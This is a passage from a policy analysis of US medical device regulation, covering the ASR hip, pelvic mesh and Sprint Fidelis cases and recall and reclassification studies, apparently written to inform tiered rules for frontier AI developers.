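An ordinary artificial hip has a metal ball that turns in a plastic cup, and the plastic slowly wears away. Makers hoped that a metal cup would last longer in younger, more active patients. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, reports that, in theory, very smooth metal surfaces trap a film of fluid between them and barely touch.

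DePuy sold two versions of its ASR hip implant. The ASR XL was a total hip replacement, in which the surgeon removes the top of the thigh bone. The resurfacing version kept most of that bone and capped it with metal. Both used the same cup, according to lecture slides from Newcastle University. That cup went through two FDA routes within a few years. The FDA let the XL go through 510(k) but required premarket approval (PMA) for the resurfacing version, because resurfacing was a new technique.

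Metal-on-metal total hips were in Class III, and an FDA panel had recommended in August 2001 that they stay there because too little was known to write special controls, according to the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016). But the agency had not yet called for PMA applications for these hips, so DePuy only had to find predicates. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists three: the company's own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cup, a metal hip system from Wright Medical, and the heads and sleeves of an older DePuy product. The company argued that the designs, materials and intended uses were similar, and it cited no study in patients.

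*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traced the ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before the ASR XL because too many patients needed a revision, a second operation to replace the implant.

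According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. The researchers called this a "split predicate." The ASR XL did not break the FDA's ban on split predicates because the FDA defines the term more narrowly, excluding the mixing of technical features.

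The hip implant had been on sale since 2005, and the July 2008 decision that the ancestry study gives as its clearance only added larger sizes. DePuy cited the original ASR as a predicate, supplied no clinical data and wrote that the larger sizes raised no new safety issues, according to the FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*. The 2008 clearance looks harder to defend than the first one because Australian data had by then shown that the resurfacing version, which used the same cup, was failing unusually often.

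DePuy had tested the ASR on machines that simulate walking. In a 2005 debate, Derek McMinn, who designed its main rival, the Birmingham hip, argued that the ASR's shallower cup, inner rim and manufacturing process could all increase wear. McMinn had an obvious commercial interest, but later evidence supports his point about the cup. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, examinations of more than 2,000 failed hips from several makers found more wear than the bench tests submitted for clearance had predicted. Hips with larger heads, cups that covered less of the head, or most of the load on the cup's rim tended to shed more metal. The FDA has since helped develop harsher tests.

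A 510(k) review could have included a harsher test, so the comparison with predicates does not fully explain this failure. But someone would have had to know in 2005 which test to run. Even in 2016, the FDA said it lacked the information to set technical specifications for these hips, which is a good reason to have them in Class III and not to clear them by comparison.

**Detection after sale.** Australia's national joint registry records hip replacements and counts revisions. Its director, Graves, who also co-wrote the ancestry study, writes in *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011) that the registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006. The 2007 report put the revision rate at 5.16% after two years, compared with a normal rate of about 1% a year. In 2008 the registry found that the XL was an outlier too.

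Cohen reports that the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy blamed surgeons' technique. Graves disagreed, because surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few. DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia at the end of 2009 but kept selling it elsewhere. In August 2010, DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) announced the worldwide recall, citing new figures from England and Wales: within five years, about 12% of patients with the resurfacing version and 13% of those with the XL had needed a revision. DePuy told a Senate inquiry (Parliament of Australia) that the Australian five-year figures were 10.9% and 7.8%, respectively. The two registries' rates for the XL differed, but both were well above normal.

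The United States had no national joint registry at the time, so the clearest warnings came from abroad. Whatever the faults of the original clearance, stopping sales in late 2007 would have spared everyone who received DePuy's hip in the nearly three years that followed.

*Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that DePuy has never accepted that its ASR XL hip was defective. Its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, nonetheless offered an estimated $2.47 billion at the end of 2013 to settle with around 8,000 US litigants. Because the hip was cleared through 510(k), the company could not rely on the protection from lawsuits that *Riegel* gives to devices with premarket approval.

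The full approval process did catch a problem with the resurfacing version of DePuy's ASR hip. In the trial for the American application, 4.9% of patients with the ASR fractured the neck of the thigh bone within two years, and the FDA pressed DePuy to explain one experienced surgeon's high rate. In August 2009 the agency told DePuy that it could not approve the device without significant additional data. DePuy withdrew the application, and the FDA never approved the resurfacing version. The head of the company called the withdrawal "purely a business decision" in a letter published in Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System* (2012).

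That doesn't prove that reviewers would have stopped the XL. A broken femoral neck is a hazard of resurfacing, and a total replacement removes that part of the bone. The XL's main problem was metal debris, which revision rates alone might not have revealed. A trial would need nearly 600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% revision rate from the usual 2% after two years. Blood tests would have been quicker. In 2007 a DePuy engineer presented two-year results in which 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised levels of metal in their blood. An FDA reviewer who saw those results in a PMA application would probably have asked for more data, and the delay would have given the registries time to report.

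Since May 2016, companies have needed premarket approval to sell a metal-on-metal total hip implant in the United States. The FDA lists no approved product of that type on the market, though two metal-on-metal resurfacing devices are available.

### Mesh for pelvic organ prolapse

Pelvic organ prolapse happens when weakened tissue lets the bladder, bowel or uterus drop against the wall of the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with the patient's own tissue, but the prolapse comes back in up to 30% of cases, according to *Management of Mesh Complications after SUI and POP Repair*. Companies offered synthetic mesh, implanted through the vagina, as a stronger repair.

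The FDA cleared ProteGen, a mesh sling that supports the urethra in women with urinary incontinence, without clinical testing. Its predicate was a hernia mesh called Mersilene, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. Nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. ProteGen's maker, Boston Scientific, recalled it in 1999. It had worn through the vaginal wall in about 10% of cases, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*. Devices whose clearances relied on ProteGen kept them after the recall and served as predicates for others. The FDA cleared the first mesh made specifically for prolapse in 2001, and an estimated 100 synthetic meshes came onto the market, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*.

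The comparison test is more to blame here than it was for the ASR, whose predicates at least did the same job in the same joint. The FDA defined surgical mesh as a product that reinforces weak tissue, a definition broad enough to count a hernia, a leaking bladder and a prolapse as different indications within one intended use. But a mesh that works in the abdomen may not work in the vaginal wall, which is thin, moves, and lies against the bladder and bowel. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* warns that a hidden design flaw can pass to many later devices when nobody has properly assessed the predicate.

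The evidence the FDA asked for was also weak. Its 1999 guidance told mesh companies to report how much force would tear or burst the product, but not how it held up under repeated strain. Researchers then knew little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor, so nobody could say what a good result would be. Some of the worst complications, such as inflammation and painful shrinkage of the mesh, have little to do with strength. *Post-Hysterectomy Vaginal Vault Prolapse*, a review from August 2026, gives rates of mesh exposure or erosion from 4% to 40%. A range that wide must partly reflect differences between products and studies.

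Slow action explains the mesh case better than slow detection does. When the FDA first warned doctors in October 2008, it had more than 1,000 reports of serious complications. It proposed moving the mesh from Class II to Class III in 2014 and did so in 2016, when it also required PMA applications, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). On April 16, 2019, more than ten years after the first warning, it ordered the last two manufacturers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling mesh for transvaginal repair of prolapse.

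*FDA orders manufacturers of surgical pelvic mesh to stop selling all devices* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2019) reported that the products were unsafe, but the FDA gave a narrower reason. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, said the agency needed evidence that mesh worked better than surgery without it, and that the applications lacked this evidence. The companies had never had to make that comparison under 510(k).

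The full approval process stopped the mesh in 2019, but it might not have done so in 2001. Early studies reported that the repair held in close to 95% of patients. If the FDA had accepted a short trial that measured only whether the organs stayed in place, it could easily have approved the mesh. The 2019 decision depended on comparing mesh with ordinary surgery and considering long-term safety.

The order did not cover mesh slings for incontinence or mesh that surgeons place through the abdomen, according to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG, 2025). Studies that followed women with slings for more than ten years found that over 80% were cured or improved, although the mesh became exposed in 5% to 10%, according to *Reconstructive Surgery of the Female Genital, Urethral, and Anal Tract*. ProteGen is also in these slings' chain of predicates, so a device with a bad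 predicate is not necessarily bad.

### An approved device that failed

The Sprint Fidelis was a lead, the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic made it thinner than its earlier leads, and the FDA approved it in 2004 as a Class III device. The conductors inside it could fracture. A patient might then get painful shocks for no reason, or no shock during a cardiac arrest. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. In 2009 the company said that at least 13 deaths might be connected with the lead, including some during surgery to remove it.

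Medtronic applied through a PMA supplement rather than a 510(k), building on its approval for an earlier lead, and the FDA did not require a trial in patients. In practice, reviewers had to decide whether the new lead was enough like the old one, which is close to the question in a 510(k) review. Rita Redberg, the hip ancestry study's senior author, called in a UCSF news release (2013) for randomized trials on top of premarket approval. Detection was imperfect here too, since doctors at a Minneapolis heart centre noticed the fractures among their own patients and published their findings months before Medtronic stopped sales.

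The injured patients were in a weaker legal position than ASR XL patients. In 2010 a federal appeals court relied on *Riegel* to uphold the dismissal of their lawsuits, although Medtronic agreed to a settlement.

The Birmingham hip, the ASR's rival, had similar but milder problems. The FDA gave it full approval in 2006, and in 2015 its maker, Smith & Nephew, withdrew the smaller sizes and advised against using it in women.

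### How far the cases generalize

Defenders of 510(k) can reply that the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year and that very few fail as the ASR did. Australian data on hip implants give this reply some support. Graves reported in 2011 that 95% of Australian hip patients still had a working joint after ten years, even though Australia also did not require clinical evidence for a new hip.

Even some metal-on-metal hips have done well. In *Long-term clinical outcomes of the Biomet M2a-38*, Jones, Gaillard-Campbell and Gross (2023) followed 335 hips at one practice in South Carolina and estimated that 97.6% would still be in place after 20 years. Biomet had also compared this product family with predicate devices (*510(k) Summary*, 2004). At a Finnish hospital, however, Holappa, Kettunen and colleagues (2022) found only 89.6% survival at ten years for a metal-on-metal hip with a 38 mm head.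 Results from a single clinic, good or bad, are a poor guide to a whole type of device.

The ancestry study has a similar limitation. It traced one failed hip, the ASR XL, to three discredited designs, but all metal-on-metal total hips cleared by comparison, including the ones that lasted, probably have much the same ancestors. The ancestry explains how the ASR XL could go on sale without a trial, but not why the ASR did worse than similar hips. The shallow cup probably had more to do with that.

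Case histories like these can show how a harmful device got past reviewers and which test might have stopped it. They can't show how often this happens, because implants that work rarely get case histories. To measure how often devices fail, researchers have to count failures among both cleared and approved devices, and those counts can miss some failures too. The ASR was a Class III device, but the FDA classified its recall as Class II, the middle level of seriousness, according to the agency's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), so a study that counts only Class I recalls would leave it out.

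## Recall studies of cleared and approved devices

Researchers usually measure how often medical devices go wrong by counting recalls. The FDA publishes recalls and links each one to the device's clearance or approval, so researchers can study tens of thousands of products without patient records. By this measure, companies recall a larger share of approved devices than of cleared ones. This is surprising if premarket approval (PMA) is the stricter test, but what counts as a recall explains part of the difference.

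### What a recall count measures

A recall does not always take a device out of use. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) describes a silicone breathing tube that could block patients' airways. The recall began in 2022 with updated instructions, and the manufacturer did not tell customers to stop using the tube until July 2024. The FDA puts a recall in Class I if the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II recalls involve reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm. Class III recalls are for faults unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a package that gave the date of manufacture as the expiry date. Of the 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 350 were in Class I, 3,468 in Class II and 116 in Class III.

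Companies found the problem in 96% of these recalls. The FDA identified it in 145 cases and formally requested a recall in one, and it has not ordered a recall since 1992. A recall count therefore partly measures how hard companies look for faults and how readily they act on them, so a careful company can have more recalls than a careless one that makes worse products.

The FDA relies on reports of harm to find problems that companies miss or ignore, and many reports arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, and more than two-thirds of the late reports came over six months after the company learned of the event. Many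 other reports had missing or invalid dates. These figures exclude events that companies never reported. In 2023, an FDA investigator discovered that one company had not reported burns to patients from its warming blankets. The recall began in December 2024.

The class of a recall is also a poor measure of total harm. GAO counted 500 recalls of orthopaedic devices over the five years, only two of them in Class I. For anaesthesia devices, a group that includes ventilators, 93 of 261 recalls were in Class I. A failed ventilator can kill a patient in minutes, while a bad artificial joint usually causes years of pain and another operation. Counts of Class I recalls therefore give most weight to sudden, life-threatening failures.

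Some harmful devices are never recalled. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, without a recall. Morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the abdomen and can spread cancerous cells, were not formally recalled when safety concerns arose. The researchers conclude that recalls probably understate safety problems. Recall counts are still useful for comparing similar devices that companies and doctors monitor about equally closely, but much less so for comparing a pacemaker with a thermometer.

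### Devices with recalled predicates

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examines 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021, to find out whether it matters that companies can cite recalled predicates. The researchers could identify the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of those devices (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

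The 44.1% figure needs a comparison with devices that had no recall. The researchers therefore also examined 265 later devices that companies had brought to market by citing devices from the original group as predicates. They compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.40 times as likely to have a later Class I recall. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 3.59 to 11.40. The estimate is imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

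The FDA cleared the Alaris infusion pump in 2014. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that its maker had cited three earlier designs. Two of them had been through several Class I recalls since 2009, and both still had unresolved recalls covering thousands of units at the time of clearance, so a reviewer could have asked about those faults.

Usually, though, a reviewer could not have known that a predicate would be recalled. Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. Biomet, for example, recalled an artificial shoulder nine years after clearance because it fractured too often. Six of its seven predicates had some kind of recall at some point, but Connecticut Public mentions only two with Class II recalls before the shoulder went on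 sale. Even a strict rule against recalled predicates would have missed most of the links that Kadakia and colleagues found.

Late recalls can still be evidence about the new device. If a company copies a hidden design fault, the old and new products may both fail, and nobody will know until patients have used them for some time. But a company that updates its own product often cites the previous version, and a single recall can cover both. A researcher counting by clearance number might then count one faulty component twice, as a recalled predicate and a recalled descendant.

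Eric Henry, who advises device companies at the law firm King & Spalding, raised another objection in an interview with Schmitt (2023). A company may have fixed the fault that led to the predicate's recall, in which case the recall is no reason to distrust a device based on the corrected version. This is a good argument against treating every recalled predicate as defective, but it doesn't explain why devices with recalled predicates are recalled more often on average. If repairs always solved the problem and nothing else differed between devices with and without recalled predicates, the two groups should have about the same recall rate.

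*An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023) reports the FDA's reply that there had been "less than 150" recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway, or about one in 800. But this compares five years of recalls with several decades of clearances, including many products no longer on sale, so it makes the risk look smaller than it is. The FDA was right that Class I recalls are rare among cleared devices, but that does not show that the choice of predicate is unimportant.

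**A larger study.** In the same issue of JAMA, Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, analysed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. They used software to extract the predicates from public documents and counted Class I and Class II recalls up to the end of 2020. Companies had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%. The results on predicates were:

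- **Ongoing recalls.** About 94% of the devices cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8% that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.31 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none (95% interval 2.84 to 15.77).
- **Number.** The average device cited 2.6 predicates. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between devices) went with a recall probability 1.25 points higher.
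- **Age.** The newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average. When it was one standard deviation older, the recall probability was 0.78 points lower.

The largest of these effects is an increase of about 81% over the average recall rate, far less than the sixfold difference in the smaller study. The two studies measured different things. Everhart and colleagues included the much more common Class II recalls and looked at recalls already under way, which is closer to what a reviewer can act on. Ongoing status is still a rough measure, because the FDA is slow to close recalls. GAO found that the agency missed its three-month goal for closing completed recalls 74% of the time, so some predicates with ongoing recalls had probably already been repaired.

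If anything, newer predicates were associated with more recalls, which casts doubt on the FDA's 2018 idea of drawing attention to predicates more than ten years old. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* suggests that people may understand the safety of new predicates less well, and that unfamiliar combinations of older devices can cause unexpected problems. Both explanations are plausible, but the effects are small and the researchers called their analysis exploratory. Old predicates may also be common in fields where the technology changes slowly and most of its problems are already known.

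### What a relative risk of 6.4 means

Dubin and colleagues found that about 0.8% of the cleared devices they followed, for between 2 and 12 years, had a Class I recall. At that rate, about 8 of every 1,000 devices would have one. Among 1,000 devices with recalled predicates and 6.4 times that risk, about 51 would, or between 29 and 91 using the ends of the confidence interval. That is a large increase in a serious kind of failure, but about 949 of the devices with recalled predicates would have no Class I recall.

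In the study by Everhart and colleagues, about 6% of devices cited a predicate with an ongoing recall, or 60 in every 1,000. At the higher risk, about 3 of these 60 would have a Class I recall, as would 7 or 8 of the other 940. If the FDA refused all recalled predicates, it would prevent at most 3 of these roughly 11 Class I recalls, and it would stop or delay 57 devices that would never have had one. It might not prevent even 3, because a company could submit the same design with a different predicate.

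The recall figures are a better argument for questioning companies that use recalled predicates than for banning the practice. According to the University of Minnesota, companies did not have to disclose that a predicate had an ongoing recall. Everhart argued that they should explain why their device is not subject to the same safety concerns. This would mean some paperwork for the 60 companies, and it might catch a copied fault before the device went on sale. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance on choosing predicates took much the same approach.

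The calculation also changes with the type of device. The table below uses counts from Dubin and colleagues and, as a simplification, applies the same relative risk to each group.

| Cleared devices, 2008–2017 | Number | With a Class I recall | Rate at 6.4 times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 1,196 | 41 (3.4%) | 22% |
| Cardiovascular | 3,785 | 70 (1.8%) | 12% |
| All specialties | 28,246 | 216 (0.8%) | 5% |
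| Orthopaedics | 5,375 | 6 (0.1%) | 0.7% |

A recalled predicate would be a strong reason to examine a ventilator more closely but a weak reason to do so for a bone screw, at least as a sign of a future Class I recall.

These differences between specialties may also explain part of the sixfold risk. A new ventilator generally has an older ventilator as its predicate. If ventilators as a group have many recalls, new ones tend to have both recalled predicates and recalls of their own, even when no fault passes from one to the next. Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls to reduce this confounding, but matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure and match on. For example, two infusion pumps can have the same product code even if one is rarely used and the other runs day and night in intensive care.

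Newer data confirm that recall rates vary by type of device. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,194 plastic surgery devices with 45,182 other devices, all of which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route between 2008 and 2023. Companies had recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of the others.

### Why approved devices have more recalls

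Critics of 510(k) clearance often point out that most of the worst recalls involve cleared devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on the American and European systems, includes a count of 113 of the highest-risk recalls, 71% of which involved cleared devices. HealthDay's *Before and After Market Testing Rare for Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) reports the same share, 112 of 157, for heart devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022. But nearly all devices that go through FDA review are cleared, so they would account for most recalls even if they were safer than approved ones.

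Dubin and colleagues avoided this mistake by starting from all devices instead of from recalls. They followed 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared and 310 that it approved from 2008 to 2017, through the end of 2019. Companies recalled 10.7% of the cleared devices and 27.1% of the approved ones. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.8% and 5.2%.

The approved devices still had a higher risk of recall after the researchers allowed for time on the market. Among devices not yet recalled, approved devices were 2.74 times as likely as cleared ones to have a first recall at any given time (95% interval 2.19 to 3.44). For Class I recalls the ratio was 7.30 (4.39 to 12.13), though this is based on only 16 approved devices.

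The law requires PMA for devices that pose high risks and about which little is known, so approved devices would probably have more recalls even if the reviews were excellent. More recalls therefore wouldn't show that full approval makes devices worse. If a heart valve and a tongue depressor have equally small flaws, only the valve is likely to need a Class I recall. A fair comparison would follow the same type of device through both clearance and PMA.

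Approved devices also get closer monitoring than cleared ones, for instance through follow-up studies and patient tracking. This monitoring uncovers more faults, and companies can recall a device only for faults they know about.

**What counts as one device.** A significantly changed version of a cleared device counts as a new device when it gets its own 510(k). When the FDA approves a new version through a PMA supplement, it lists any recall of that version under the original approval, as it did for the Sprint Fidelis lead. One approved "device" in the statistics may therefore be a family of products, any of which could fail.

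Whether a study counts each supplement as a separate approved device can reverse the result. Earlier studies found that cleared devices were between 2 and nearly 12 times as likely to be recalled as approved ones. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some of those studies counted every supplement. One counted nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 over ten. Including thousands of minor changes in the total makes the recall rate for approved devices look much lower.

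*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, covers the 373 original devices that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had also approved 10,776 supplements to them. Two-thirds of the supplements were for changes in manufacturing, and 1,635 were for changes in design or components. Companies recalled 97 of the devices (26.0%), some of them several times, for a total of 193 recalls.

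If each design change counted as a new device, there would be about 2,000 devices instead of 373. If each of the 193 recalls also involved a different version, just under 10% of the 2,000 would have been recalled, close to the 10.7% rate for cleared devices. This correction is rough, because many of the changes were too small to have needed a new 510(k) and one recall can cover several versions. Still, the gap between 27.1% and 10.7% depends a good deal on how researchers count devices.

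The changes may also add risk. For each extra supplement a year, the risk of a recall was 28% higher (95% interval 15% to 44%) and the risk of a Class I recall was 32% higher (6% to 64%). In 2010, for example, the FDA approved a change to a tube fitting on the HeartMate II, a pump for failing hearts. Two years later, the pump had a Class I recall because parts of that kind were coming loose. But a popular device may have more supplements because its maker keeps improving it, and more recalls because more patients use it. Companies also file supplements to fix faults, so a fault can come before the supplement.

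The researchers found no additional risk from panel-track supplements, the only type that requires clinical data, once they had accounted for the total number of supplements. They suggested that the clinical data may offer some protection, but with only 132 panel-track supplements in the sample, this is little more than a guess. The finding on supplements in general matters more for designing AI tiers, because a demanding first review may reveal little about a product after dozens of updates.

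### What the evidence before approval failed to predict

*Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether devices approved on better trials had fewer recalls, as they should if a strong application meant a safe device. The study covered 193 therapeutic devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. Nearly three-quarters were implants, and about half were for the heart or blood vessels.

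*Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that by July 2025, 68 of the devices (35.2%) had had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) had had at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. The pivotal studies behind the approvals had followed patients for a median of only 6 to 9 months, so they would usually have missed a fault that takes two years to appear.

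The researchers traced 71.7% of the recalls to causes from before approval, most often the design of the device or the choice of components, so many of the faults were probably present when FDA staff reviewed the application. Even a long trial can miss such a fault if it has too few patients. If a fault affects one patient in 500, a trial with 300 patients has only a 45% chance of including at least one case, and a single case may look like bad luck.

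Few features of a device or its application were associated with later recalls. Serious recalls were more common among life-supporting devices than others (46.7% against 30.1%), as one would expect. They were also more common among devices for which the FDA had required a study after approval (40.0% against 22.6%). The agency may have chosen riskier devices for further study, or the studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Either explanation would suggest that the requirement was useful.

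Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose pivotal study had no comparison group, 12.4% of those whose comparison group came from another time or setting, and 6.3% of those whose comparison group was treated at the same time. This fits the idea that better trials screen out bad devices. However, the researchers tested many features, and a few will look important by chance. Companies may also run uncontrolled trials mostly for devices used in very sick patients, where failures are more dangerous.

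Mooghali and colleagues took the lack of other associations as evidence that review before sale has limits. This is reasonable, but the study was too small to rule out useful predictors. Suppose half the devices had some feature in their applications that halved the rate of Class I recalls, from 14% to 7%. A study of 193 devices would detect that difference only about a third of the time. The sample also excludes devices that the FDA turned down or that companies abandoned after a bad trial. If reviewers had already removed the devices with the most worrying evidence, the remaining differences in evidence would be less able to predict recalls. The study shows that considerable risk remains after approval, but it can't measure how much risk the process removed.

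Some of the weakness may lie in the trials rather than in premarket review itself. In an analysis of 123 studies that supported approvals of heart devices from 2000 to 2007, only 27% were randomized, and 88% of the main outcomes were indirect measures of benefit. The evidence was even weaker for the 157 heart devices in the HealthDay report, of which only 19.1%, about 30, were clinically tested before sale. Since 45 of the 157 had premarket approval, at least 15 of those must have had no such testing, probably because they were approved through supplements.

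Better trials would therefore help, but longer ones would delay patients' access to new devices. To reach the median recall at 2.6 years, the FDA would have to keep every new device in trials for about two years longer, including the nearly two-thirds that had no serious recall in this study. For a device that treats a fatal condition, the delay could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. Requiring a proper comparison group is easier to defend than requiring several years of follow-up before a device goes on sale.

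The alternative is to find faults faster after sale. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) called for active surveillance using data from routine health care instead of waiting for someone to file a report. Mooghali and colleagues want health systems to record each device's unique identifier, so that researchers can see which patients have which model and how those patients are doing. Registries can do the same for a single type of device, as Australia's did for hips. The United States now has a large joint registry too, but according to Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, it covers only about 40% of joint replacements.

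## What happens to cost, entry and safety when a device changes class

Reclassification gives a better test of the rules than comparing recalls of approved and cleared devices, which are different products. When a device changes class, the same type of product faces one set of rules before the change and another after it. In 1994, for example, the FDA announced that daily-wear soft contact lenses would move from Class III to Class II, while extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III. Once the move took effect, a company with a new daily-wear lens could seek 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. If patents or injuries then changed for daily-wear lenses but not for extended-wear lenses, the new class is a likely cause.

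### What companies spend on each route

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) surveyed more than 200 device companies. AuntMinnie's *FDA 510(k) process unpredictable and costly, study indicates* reports that taking a product from concept to 510(k) clearance cost about $31 million on average, including $24 million for activities that depended on the FDA or related to it. For PMA, MedCity News reports an average of $94 million, including $75 million linked to the FDA.

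These figures probably overstate the burden. A device makers' association and the National Venture Capital Association supported the survey, and its lead author ran a device company and was a partner in a venture capital firm. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data but could not correct for which companies chose to answer, and companies with a grievance had the most reason to reply. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), which uses data on FDA submissions from more than 14,000 firms, says the survey's 204 respondents were mostly early-stage firms. The FDA-linked costs also include clinical trials, some of which a careful company would run anyway.

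The gap between $24 million and $75 million also doesn't measure what a company would save if its product changed class, because products that need PMA tend to be harder to develop and test.

### More products and more companies

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied two groups of device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. The first is 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to II on its own initiative, including contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. The second is types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that it moved from Class II to I in 1996 and 1998, after which their makers no longer needed 510(k) clearance. The main analysis excludes moves that companies had petitioned for. Patents for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that companies petition when they already have something to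 sell.

Rogers compared the moved types with three groups: types with similar figures before the move, types that treat similar conditions (such as extended-wear lenses), and types that the FDA moved only after the study period. The estimated effect of a move is the change in the moved types minus the change in the comparison types. If patents rise by 20 a year for the moved types and by 8 for the comparison types, the estimated effect is 12 a year. The table below uses the first comparison group, which Rogers prefers. "Uncertain" marks changes that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

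| Yearly average per device type | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| New companies filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
| Companies making their first FDA submission | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | +6% (uncertain) | $147 | −27% |
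| Reports of hospitalization | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, submissions to the FDA rose at once, while patents rose gradually over several years. Some of the early submissions were probably for products that companies had already developed or were selling in Europe, so the slower rise in patents is better evidence of new research. Rogers also finds a rise of 7.8 a year, from a base of 5.0, when counting only patents that a language model identified as describing regulated devices.

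The number of first-time companies rose by 600%, but from a low base. A typical device type went from one such company every 14 years to about one every two years. Submissions rose by roughly 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among the most experienced.

This result depends on an industry with many small firms, which may drop a project if it costs an extra $75 million. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford that much, so lighter rules would probably not create many new frontier developers. The finding would matter more if an AI tier also covered small companies that adapt other developers' models.

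For moves from Class II to I, the evidence on innovation is weaker. The rise in patents disappears when Rogers counts only non-drug health technology patents. The fall in prices is clearer, but Rogers could link only 15 of these device types to procedures in insurance claims, and ten of the 15 are blood tests or equipment for them. Rogers reports the fall as 32%, but this is a logarithmic estimate, equivalent to an actual fall of 27%. When professional medical coders matched devices to procedures, the fall was about 13%. Blood tests are close substitutes for one another, so a new supplier can easily undercut the others. Frontier models may compete on price too, but this evidence doesn't show what lighter rules would do in a market with only a few suppliers.

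Rogers's estimates have also changed between drafts. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that procedure prices fell by about 35% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version finds no clear change in prices, but it has price data for only three of the 12 device types.

### Injuries after a move

Reports of hospitalization rose by about three a year per device type after moves from Class III to II, although Rogers writes in the paper's abstract that severe adverse events do not increase. The rise is similar in size against all three comparison groups, and with an alternative statistical method it is significant against each.

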